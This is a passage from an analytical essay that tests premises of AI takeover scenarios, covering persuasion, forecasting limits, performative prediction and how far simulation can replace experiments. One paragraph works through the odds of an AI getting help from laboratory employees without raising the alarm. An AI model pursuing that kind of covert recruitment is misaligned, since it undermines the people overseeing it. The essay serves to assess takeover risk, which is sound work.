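Talking to an AI did not persuade everyone, and the effects faded. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

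An AI might make up for this by talking to the same person repeatedly and adjusting to each reply. AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, much as engineers steer chaotic systems with frequent corrections. But corrections to a chaotic process inside the brain would have to come faster than its Lyapunov time, which is under a second, and no conversation is that fast. Repeated conversations could still influence slower things, such as a person's opinions.

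How well an AI needs to predict individuals depends on its plan. Suppose it needs help from someone in a laboratory, and each of ten employees independently has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, even if the AI can't tell which one it will be. If only one particular employee can help, the chance is 20 per cent, and if all ten must agree, it is about one in ten million. Approaching all ten also gives each an opportunity to raise the alarm, and the AI might not be able to predict who would.

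## Predicting societies and events

The forecast that about 300 of 1,000 people would give to a charity assumed that each person decided alone. Electricity companies can predict a city's demand well because this assumption is close to true for households, most of which don't watch what their neighbours switch on. But if people copy one another, their random differences no longer cancel out, because one person's whim affects what the next person does.

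Suppose 1,000 people each download one of two equally good songs. If they all choose by tossing a coin, each song will almost certainly get between 45 and 55 per cent of the downloads. Now suppose each song starts with one download, and each person picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. If the first person chooses song A, the second will choose it with a probability of 2/3, and if the second does too, the third will choose it with a probability of 3/4. Under this rule, known as Pólya's urn, song A is exactly as likely to get 10 of the 1,000 downloads as 500 or 990. Even a forecaster who knows everything about the songs and the rule can't predict which song will win.

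Waiting to see the first choices makes the outcome easier to predict. If the first 100 people split evenly, each song's final share will usually be between 40 and 60 per cent. But by then, real people have already made a tenth of the choices.

### Hit songs in parallel worlds

Nobody can normally check whether a hit would have been a hit a second time, because history happens only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment that created several histories at once. The researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, who could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier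 participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. In all eight worlds, popularity was more unequal than in that group, and different worlds had different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. Success became more unequal and less predictable.

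Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", however much a forecaster knows about the songs or the participants. A defender of the strong version could reply that the eight worlds contained different people, who arrived in a different order, so a simulation with an accurate copy of each person could have predicted every chart. But the simulation would have to get many close decisions right, and noise in the brain is most likely to change those decisions. A mistake about one early listener would change the counts that everyone after him saw, so it could grow much as errors do in a chaotic system.

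The experiment is less discouraging for the middle version. A record company could run a good simulation many times and learn that a song has, say, a one-in-three chance of becoming a hit, much as weather forecasters use ensembles to estimate the chance of rain. But it would still have to release the song to find out whether it became one.

### How far a tweet will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for the same limit in real data. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would share a tweet, using only information available before anyone had shared it. Their data was 852 million tweets from February 2015, all with links to popular websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

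They scored the forecasts by

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the forecasts) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always guesses the mean scores 0. The best program scored 0.42, or 0.48 on tweets for which the researchers had complete information. Even at 0.48, the typical error is about 72 per cent of the error from always guessing the mean.

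A tweet's content hardly helped to predict its spread, since programs that used only content scored below 0.05. The best predictor was how widely the same user's earlier tweets had spread, which alone did almost as well as all the predictors together. But these programs could not understand the tweets and sorted each tweet into one of 100 topics by the words in the linked page's title. A modern language model that could recognise a good joke might do better.

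Martin and colleagues simulated a network of seven million users to find a limit on prediction that would apply to any program. Anyone who received a message passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They released the same message from the same user 1,000 times, so only chance could make the results differ. If all messages were equally catchy, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of 0.93. If catchiness varied by 15 per cent between messages, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because the catchier messages sometimes spread very widely and sometimes didn't. Small errors in the forecaster's estimate of catchiness lowered it further.

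The real Twitter was more complicated than this network, so the exact limits may be wrong, but the study's evidence that some limit exists is stronger. Martin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program's forecasts for single tweets scored only 0.34, although its predictions matched the real results almost perfectly on average. Such a program can predict roughly how far tweets of a given kind spread on average, but not which of them will spread widely.

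Forecasters predict how far a tweet will spread much better if they wait until it has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues point out that this doesn't help anyone write a successful tweet. An AGI choosing among a thousand products before launching any of them would have to make its forecasts without such early data, which is harder.

### Simulated societies

Researchers have begun to simulate whole groups of people by having a language model play each member. AgentSociety (Piao et al., 2025) simulated the daily lives of more than 10,000 people, including about five million interactions with one another and their surroundings. Light Society, also from 2025, simulated up to a billion people in simple tasks such as trust games. Researchers therefore already have enough computing power to simulate large crowds, at least crudely.

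Accuracy is much harder to establish. Piao and colleagues compared their results with known findings, for example that people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. In their simulated hurricane, travel fell and recovered much as it had during a real one. This is weak evidence, because the language model's training data probably included descriptions of such experiments and storms. A 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that researchers often checked simulations of this kind only by judging whether the behaviour looked believable.

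A fairer test would use many events that had not happened yet. If a real market could have produced several different hits, an accurate simulation will often predict the wrong one, and a poor simulation may predict the right one by luck. Researchers can tell the two apart only by collecting many forecasts and checking, for instance, whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

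### Whether people are already near the limit

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about elections, wars, prices and court cases. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the AI systems that enter them usually consist of a general language model and a program that guides it through lengthy research. They don't simulate a society person by person. One such system was asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 16 websites in the first two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent.

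In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They argue that computers are good at chess because it depends on fast calculation, whereas election forecasts contain a large error that nobody can remove. They think skilled people already forecast almost as accurately as that error allows.

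A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, shows what such an error looks like. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event's real chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Because differences this small are hard to detect, it takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better than another.

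But the "real chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose half of those 70 per cent events have a 90 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, and that an AI can tell which is which from local newspapers. Its expected score falls from 0.21 to (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17, so 0.21 was the best possible score only for people who had not read the newspapers. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about people with the usual information and still be wrong about an AGI that has read far more.

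### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, in results from July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind scored so close to superforecasters that the differences could be due to chance. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench uses two kinds of question, some based on regular data such as share prices and others taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where people forecast or bet on events. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

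A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions AI systems have answered since, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these are real differences from how superforecasters normally work.

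It also suggests that some AI systems may merely copy the market prices they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for instance, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. Of those with enough results to test, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none beat it convincingly. Dominus used a stricter statistical test than usual because, if 500 forecasters were all exactly as good as the price, about 25 would pass the usual test by luck. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, so the result counts against people as much as AI.

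On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. However, the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

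Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores since 2024. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Tournament | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
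| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is very little evidence that either team was better, because if they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in over 93 per cent of such tournaments. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

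Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands, because AI has caught up with trained people without clearly outdoing them. But these scores don't show that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, since AI systems improving towards a much higher limit would also match people on the way. If people are near the limit, AI scores should stop rising around the human level even as the models improve. The scores changed little between spring and summer 2026, but two tournaments are too few to show whether they have reached a limit or only paused.

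Some evidence suggests that forecasting can still improve. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study that found superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, so skill had already made a large difference among people. AI systems can also use sources that people rarely have time for. To answer one question, a system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be hard if market prices already reflected everything knowable. But reporters tend to hear about the traders who win, so some of that profit may be luck.

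### Forecasting the effects of a plan

A planner needs to know what would happen if it acted, and most tournament questions don't test this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of someone who wants to know whether electing Democrats harms the American economy. A forecaster might correctly predict that a weak economy tends to follow a Democratic victory, but only because voters often turn against the governing party when the economy is already weak.

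About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study the problem. They can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, so they can see both the effect of the decision and the range of possible outcomes. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, so nobody knows how well AI systems answer causal questions about the real world.

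Nobody knows how well AI systems forecast many years ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their long-range predictions. On the evidence so far, an AGI would probably forecast short-term events at least as well as skilled people, and far faster. There is much less evidence that it could work out the results of a long political strategy in advance.

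### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a Sherlock Holmes story to argue that perfect forecasts of the economy were impossible. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover, and can get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Businesses and investors are in a similar position, because they react to forecasts about one another.

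Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. Suppose people are more likely to vote if they expect others to, so that

turnout = 20 + 0.6 × the published forecast,

with both in per cent. If the forecaster publishes 40, turnout will be 44, and the forecast will be wrong. The forecast that comes true is the number F for which F = 20 + 0.6F. This gives 0.4F = 20, so F is 50.

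Such a number always exists if turnout changes smoothly with the forecast. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so at some forecast in that range the two must be equal. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react. A forecaster who thought the 0.6 was 0.5 would publish 40 and be wrong by four points.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could publish each result as the next forecast. Starting from 40, the results would be 44, 46.4 and 47.8, getting closer to 50 each time. This doesn't always work. If turnout were 125 − 1.5 times the forecast, 50 would still be the right number, but a forecast of 52 would lead to 47, then 54.5, then about 43. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the same problem in machine learning, calling it "performative prediction". For example, a bank's model may predict that a borrower will default, so the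 bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a model retrained repeatedly on the results of its own predictions will settle down if people react weakly enough, given certain conditions on how its errors are measured. In the turnout example, the number multiplying the forecast must lie between −1 and 1.

If people do the opposite of what a forecast implies, every definite forecast may be wrong. Suppose every driver in a city trusts the same traffic app. If it forecasts a jam on the bridge tomorrow, everyone stays away and the bridge is clear. If it forecasts a clear bridge, everyone drives there and causes a jam. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply, because there is no forecast between "jam" and "clear". The app could instead publish a probability. If the chance of a jam were 100 per cent minus the published chance, a forecast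 of 50 per cent would be correct, but it would not help anyone decide when to leave.

In other cases, several forecasts can each make themselves true. If savers trust an AGI's forecast that a bank will fail, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, but a forecast that it is safe would have kept it open. The AGI would be choosing the outcome rather than predicting it. *Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether false information could make itself true in a music market like the earlier one. The researchers showed 12,207 participants false rankings, with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

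An AGI could avoid some of these problems by keeping its forecasts secret, but only until it acted on them. If it expected a share price to rise and bought heavily, its purchases would raise the price immediately and reduce its profit. In *Facing Complexity*, Gershenson (2011) recommends adapting to such systems instead of trying to predict them. His example is traffic lights that favour whichever street has more cars waiting, which he reports cut waiting times by more than half.

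### Opponents who also forecast

Holmes can escape Morgenstern's endless reasoning by tossing a coin. If he gets off at Canterbury on heads and stays on to Dover on tails, Moriarty has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right station, however well he understands Holmes. John von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed the chase in their 1944 book on game theory, assuming that Holmes would gain more by reaching Dover and escaping to the Continent. They found that both men should choose at random with unequal odds, which gives Holmes a 48 per cent chance of being caught.

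A better forecaster gains something only if the opponent fails to randomise well. If Holmes unknowingly chose Canterbury 60 per cent of the time, Moriarty could go there every time and catch him in 60 per cent of cases. People are bad at behaving randomly, so an AGI would often have this advantage. An opponent could remove it by tossing a coin or using a random number generator to choose. Wolpert's theorem shows that two equally capable AGIs could not both predict each other perfectly. Each would also have good reason to be unpredictable.

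Forecasting skill may also spread quickly. Jeffrey Liang, who built the AI that won the Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on it, yet beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders predicts that AI will soon dominate prediction markets and leave ordinary traders little chance of a profit. Once most traders use similar systems, prices will already reflect those systems' forecasts, so an AGI would have to forecast better than they do to make money. It would also have to forecast better than its rivals' systems to gain an advantage in a war or an election, so the weak version of the claim is much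 less likely to hold against rivals with comparable AI than against people without it.

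## Whether simulation can replace physical experiments

Unlike investors and opponents, proteins and metals don't react to forecasts, so simulation has a better chance of replacing tests in engineering and medicine than in politics. The seventh premise is that it can replace enough of these tests that the time needed to run them no longer limits progress.

Kevin Kelly's 2008 essay in The Technium argued that simulation can't replace physical experiments. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In his view, nobody could learn how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He accepted that computers would one day simulate a cell faster than the real one lives, but argued that scientists would still have to check the simulation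 against real cells, at the pace of real cells. If an afternoon's simulation showed a drug adding 20 years to people's lives, finding out whether it did so in real people would still take decades.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, concedes that models need to be checked against the physical world. But it argues that once part of a model has passed those checks, an AI can reuse that part millions of times faster than real time, much as engineers now design bridges by calculating from known laws.

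The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often the checks must happen. Suppose scientists need a year to validate a simulator that then replaces a hundred one-month tests. If those tests would otherwise run one after another, the simulator saves more than seven years. But an AGI would still have to wait out that first year, and it would save much less time if every new product needed its own validation.

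### How much time simulation could save

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend eight thinking and two waiting for tests that more computing can't shorten. An AGI that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about three days, but the project would still take just over two years. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1,000), or about 5.

If simulation also replaced nine tests in ten and took negligible time, the remaining tests would take 2 per cent of the project's original time. The overall speedup would rise to about 48 times, and the project would take 76 days. To finish within two weeks, the AGI would have to eliminate about 98.5 per cent of the testing time.

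These figures assume all the tests are equally long. Suppose instead that the two years consist of nine one-month tests and a final test of 15 months. Replacing the nine short tests would still leave 15 months of waiting, so the project would become only about eight times faster. The last test before people use a product is often the longest, as with medicines, and also the hardest to replace.

### Fewer tests, or faster ones

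The companion website If Anyone Builds It argues that the need for tests is a weaker limit than it seems, because a fast thinker can use extra thought to reduce it. It lists six ways:

- Work out the answer from data that already exist.
- Find a quicker test that is just as reliable.
- Run many quick but unreliable tests at once and combine the results.
- Test many things in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
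- Build equipment that does the experiments faster.
- Build something that works whichever of the ten likeliest answers is true, and skip the test.

Some quick, imperfect tests can help a great deal. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If an AGI runs it 15 times and goes with the majority, it will be right 99.6 per cent of the time, provided the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't remove an error that all the tests share, though. If a drug is harmless to mice but poisonous to people, 15 experiments on mice will all be misleading.

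Testing many possibilities together and then untangling the results can save even more. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist can give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit position. Each mixture contains every compound with a 1 in that position. Writing a 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 for each that doesn't, in order, gives the number of the right compound. All ten tests can run at the same time, so the search takes no longer than a single test. The search becomes harder if several compounds work or if some of them interfere with each other.

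*Think Twice* suggests speeding up experiments by making them smaller. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The 56-metre fall from the tower takes 3.4 seconds and a one-millimetre fall takes 0.014 seconds, so the small experiment is about 240 times faster. This works because gravity follows the same law at both sizes, but a smaller, faster version of a patient's liver might not respond in the same way as the real one.

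The Human Genome Project shows that people can speed up tests while a project is under way. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. But reading DNA doesn't require waiting for a person to age or a disease to develop, which are the kinds of delay Kelly had in mind.

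### What the history of invention shows

*Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that an AGI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. It responds to Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity Institute's protein scenario and objects that the AGI would have to get everything right without trial and error.

The post's evidence is the history of earlier inventions. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Both projects built on decades of earlier work. By the post's count, the first aeroplanes took 27 years from early work to mass production, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years from first synthesis to mass production. Submarines took 63 years from a working prototype to sinking a warship.

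One commenter replied that inventors were not working steadily on these problems throughout. Some had little reason to hurry, and others had to wait for better materials. The dates therefore show the total delay but not how much of it came from tests. *Think Twice* describes a delay that tests did not cause. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one to carry people flew in 1783.

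*Contra EY* also argues that simulation couldn't replace trial and error unless it were both perfect and efficient. It says efficient simulation may be impossible because many useful problems may be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that even a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most ordinary proteins well. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are unlikely to be among the worst cases.

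An AGI could also choose problems it knew how to solve. According to the comments on the post, it could build with proteins whose behaviour is easy to predict, even if the design then needed more parts. This weakens the post's objection that AlphaFold has gaps, since a designer can avoid them but a biologist studying a natural protein can't.

The post's evidence about manufacturing is more convincing. It quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who says a complex chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product, even when the factory already has the right machines. An AGI might reduce this to ten weeks or even one, but it would first have to design, build and install faster machines, because simulation can show which chip to make but doesn't speed up the factory.

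### A growth model with slow tests

Luuk tried to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery when every idea needs a test. In his model, an agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the available ideas are productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is

b + (1 − b)r.

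If r is 5 per cent, an ordinary agent with a b of 0.1 has a 14.5 per cent chance of success, and a superintelligence with a b of 0.9 has a 90.5 per cent chance. The superintelligence therefore finds its next productive idea about 6.2 times faster. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, from none when every idea is productive to a maximum of b_high/b_low, which is 9 here.

Luuk then simulated agents searching for 100 possible discoveries among 900 ideas that led nowhere. Some discoveries could be tested only after others had been made, and the agents knew a tenth of them at the start. A test took 1 unit of time in a digital domain and 100 in a physical one. The table gives the average time the agents took to find all the improvements they could.

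| Agent | Digital domain | Physical domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (b = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (b = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect (b = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

Even the perfect agent took about 96 times longer in the physical domain. Luuk concludes that the time needed for tests sets a minimum that no amount of intelligence can lower. The comparison is imperfect because he also made ideas interact in more complicated ways in the physical domain.

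The 96-fold gap follows almost directly from the assumptions. Agents typically confirmed 9 to 12 discoveries per run, and each discovery needed a test that took 100 units of time, so nine discoveries took 900 units. The model doesn't include the length of a real test. If a test takes a month, the perfect agent needs about nine months. If it takes a day, the agent needs about nine days, which is quick enough for a fast takeoff.

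The ninefold ceiling depends just as much on an assumed value of b, which nobody has measured for human scientists. When Luuk set the weaker agent's b to 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the superintelligence finished about 55 times sooner in the physical domain. With b at 0.0009, the ceiling was 1,000 and the superintelligence finished about 82 times sooner.

The model's most important assumption, which Luuk calls its strongest, is that a test takes the same time whoever runs it. He argues that scientists would first have to validate any faster method by experiment, but accepts that later tests could then become much faster, as they did in the Human Genome Project. The agents in his model also test only one idea at a time. If they could test every available idea at once, the total time would depend mainly on the longest chain of discoveries that each depend on the previous one. Luuk is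 right that testing ideas in parallel wouldn't shorten any single test, but it could greatly shorten the whole search.

The model also assumes that simulation can't replace any test, so the model can't be evidence against the seventh premise. If simulation did nine-tenths of the perfect agent's physical tests at digital speed, the agent's time would fall from 902 units to about 99.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

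Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the case for slower progress differently in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much faster a field would advance if it had more intelligence but everything else stayed the same, just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker but no more land.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again describes an AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, a web page that illustrates his argument, lists five things that would limit even a data centre full of such AIs. Experiments take time, some necessary data don't exist yet, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist a change or have to take part in it, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

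Amodei expected AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. His informed guess was that it could make biology advance about ten times faster, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. Amdahl's law gives the same tenfold speed-up if thinking is very fast and unavoidable tests take up a tenth of the original time. That would transform medicine but still be far too slow for a fast takeoff that depended on new biology.

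### Automated laboratories

An AGI could also save time by running real experiments more efficiently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to update its model and choose the next one.

One such laboratory, SAMPLE, designs and tests enzymes. Going from a design to a measurement takes about nine hours, partly because SAMPLE makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of waiting for living cells to grow. *Think Twice* had proposed a similar approach, using chemical systems that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. Even if the program chose each design instantly, 20 rounds at SAMPLE's speed would still take seven and a half days.

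*Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes another system, CAMEO, which studies how a material's composition affects its structure and properties. In 2020 its developers reported that it had found a better material for optical memory after measuring 19 of 177 samples, in 10 hours instead of an estimated 90. By choosing its measurements well, CAMEO avoided nearly nine in ten of them, close to the share in the earlier example. But all 177 samples already existed, so CAMEO didn't save any of the time needed to make them.

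Engineers have also shortened the tests themselves. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a laboratory in which chemicals flow and react continuously while sensors measure them every half second. Earlier versions waited up to an hour for each reaction to finish. The new one collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, which is direct evidence that the length of a test is not fixed.

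These laboratories work within narrow limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people chose the goals and tools in the demonstrations, and that a few demonstrations can't show how often something dangerous would happen. A fully automated laboratory may still handle only one kind of task. Mistakes also do more damage, because a wrong command can break equipment or waste scarce material.

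### New materials

Researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, used simulation to choose compounds that should be stable, and robots then mixed and heated powders to make them. In 2023 the researchers reported making more than 40 new compounds in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations had assumed that each element had its own positions, so they described an orderly compound that the robots had not made. The A-Lab's software relied on the same assumption when it matched the X-ray measurements to that orderly structure, so the experiment did not reveal the simulation's error.

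The A-Lab's researchers published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about novelty and which compounds they had made. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the A-Lab did make target compounds by the corrected criteria, but they should not all be treated as new discoveries. An AGI that ran thousands of automated tests would need independent checks of this kind, which would also take time.

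Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes materials with requested properties, had a similar problem in 2025. The researchers asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposed compounds and measured 169. An error of about 16 per cent is small enough for deciding which compounds to make first. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the compound was a disordered one known since the 1970s and was in MatterGen's training data.

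Claims about how much AI speeds up materials research may also be unreliable. A widely publicised 2024 paper reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they used AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

### New medicines

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, estimates that making a compound takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Some long-term effects take decades to appear. Simulation is most useful at the start of drug development, because chemists can make only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³³ possible drug-like molecules.

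Several drugs found with simulation or AI have now reached patients. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Physics-based simulations of how strongly candidate molecules would bind to their target had helped its discoverers choose the molecule, but the final trials still took about two years.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal disease that scars the lungs. That took about 18 months. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. After more than three years of trials in people, this was still early evidence. Also in 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because longer-term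 results didn't confirm promising early signs.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how AI-discovered drugs had done in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. The samples are small, but AI seems better at predicting a molecule's properties than at predicting whether it will cure a disease.

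An AGI could shorten trials by designing more effective drugs, which need fewer patients to test. To detect a drug's average benefit, researchers need roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If d is 0.2, they need about 400 patients per group, but if d is 1, about 16 are enough. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly.

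Rare side effects are harder to rule out. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. So they would need about 3,000 patients to show that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. If the harm appears only after five years, they have to wait that long, unless they already understand its cause well enough to predict it.

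Regulators have begun to accept simulation for some tests that come before human trials. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. It did not propose to replace human trials.

### Where simulation removes most tests

The middle version of the claim fares very differently from one technology to another.

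| Technology | What simulation can mostly replace | What still needs a physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bridges and buildings | Tests of the complete structure | Soil and materials |
| Aircraft | Wind-tunnel tests of wings | The finished aircraft and any new components |
| Computer chips | Trial versions made to check the logic | The first manufactured chip |
| Proteins that bind to a target | Screening of thousands of candidates | A small number of designs |
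| New materials | The first search among candidates | Whether the material forms, and in what structure |
| Medicines | Part of the search, and some animal tests | Benefits and rare harms in patients |

Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, because computers could calculate the airflow. The complete 787 still spent 20 months in flight tests. In January 2013, two 787 batteries overheated within days of each other, and regulators grounded every 787. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. Calculation failed for the batteries because they were a newer component with less of a record than wings, whose physics engineers knew well.

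Past tests can make later ones unnecessary. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992 and for the next three decades relied on simulations and smaller experiments to check that its weapons would work. Its scientists already had data from more than 1,000 explosions and were mostly maintaining existing designs.

Some physical tests are still necessary even with excellent simulators. Chip designers know the exact logic a chip should follow and simulate it extensively before manufacture. Yet a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens found that only 14 per cent of chip projects reached production without a revision to the first manufactured version. Manufacturing takes 14 to 24 weeks, so each revision can add months.

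Protein design has improved enough to make the Singularity Institute's scenario more plausible than it was in 2008. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target, with an average of about 46 per cent. If a molecular device needed 20 new parts, each with a 46 per cent chance of working, and the AGI ordered one version of each, the chance that all 20 would work is about one in five million. If it ordered ten versions of each and a laboratory tested them separately, the chance of finding a working version of every part would be about 96 per cent. Both calculations assume that the designs fail independently.

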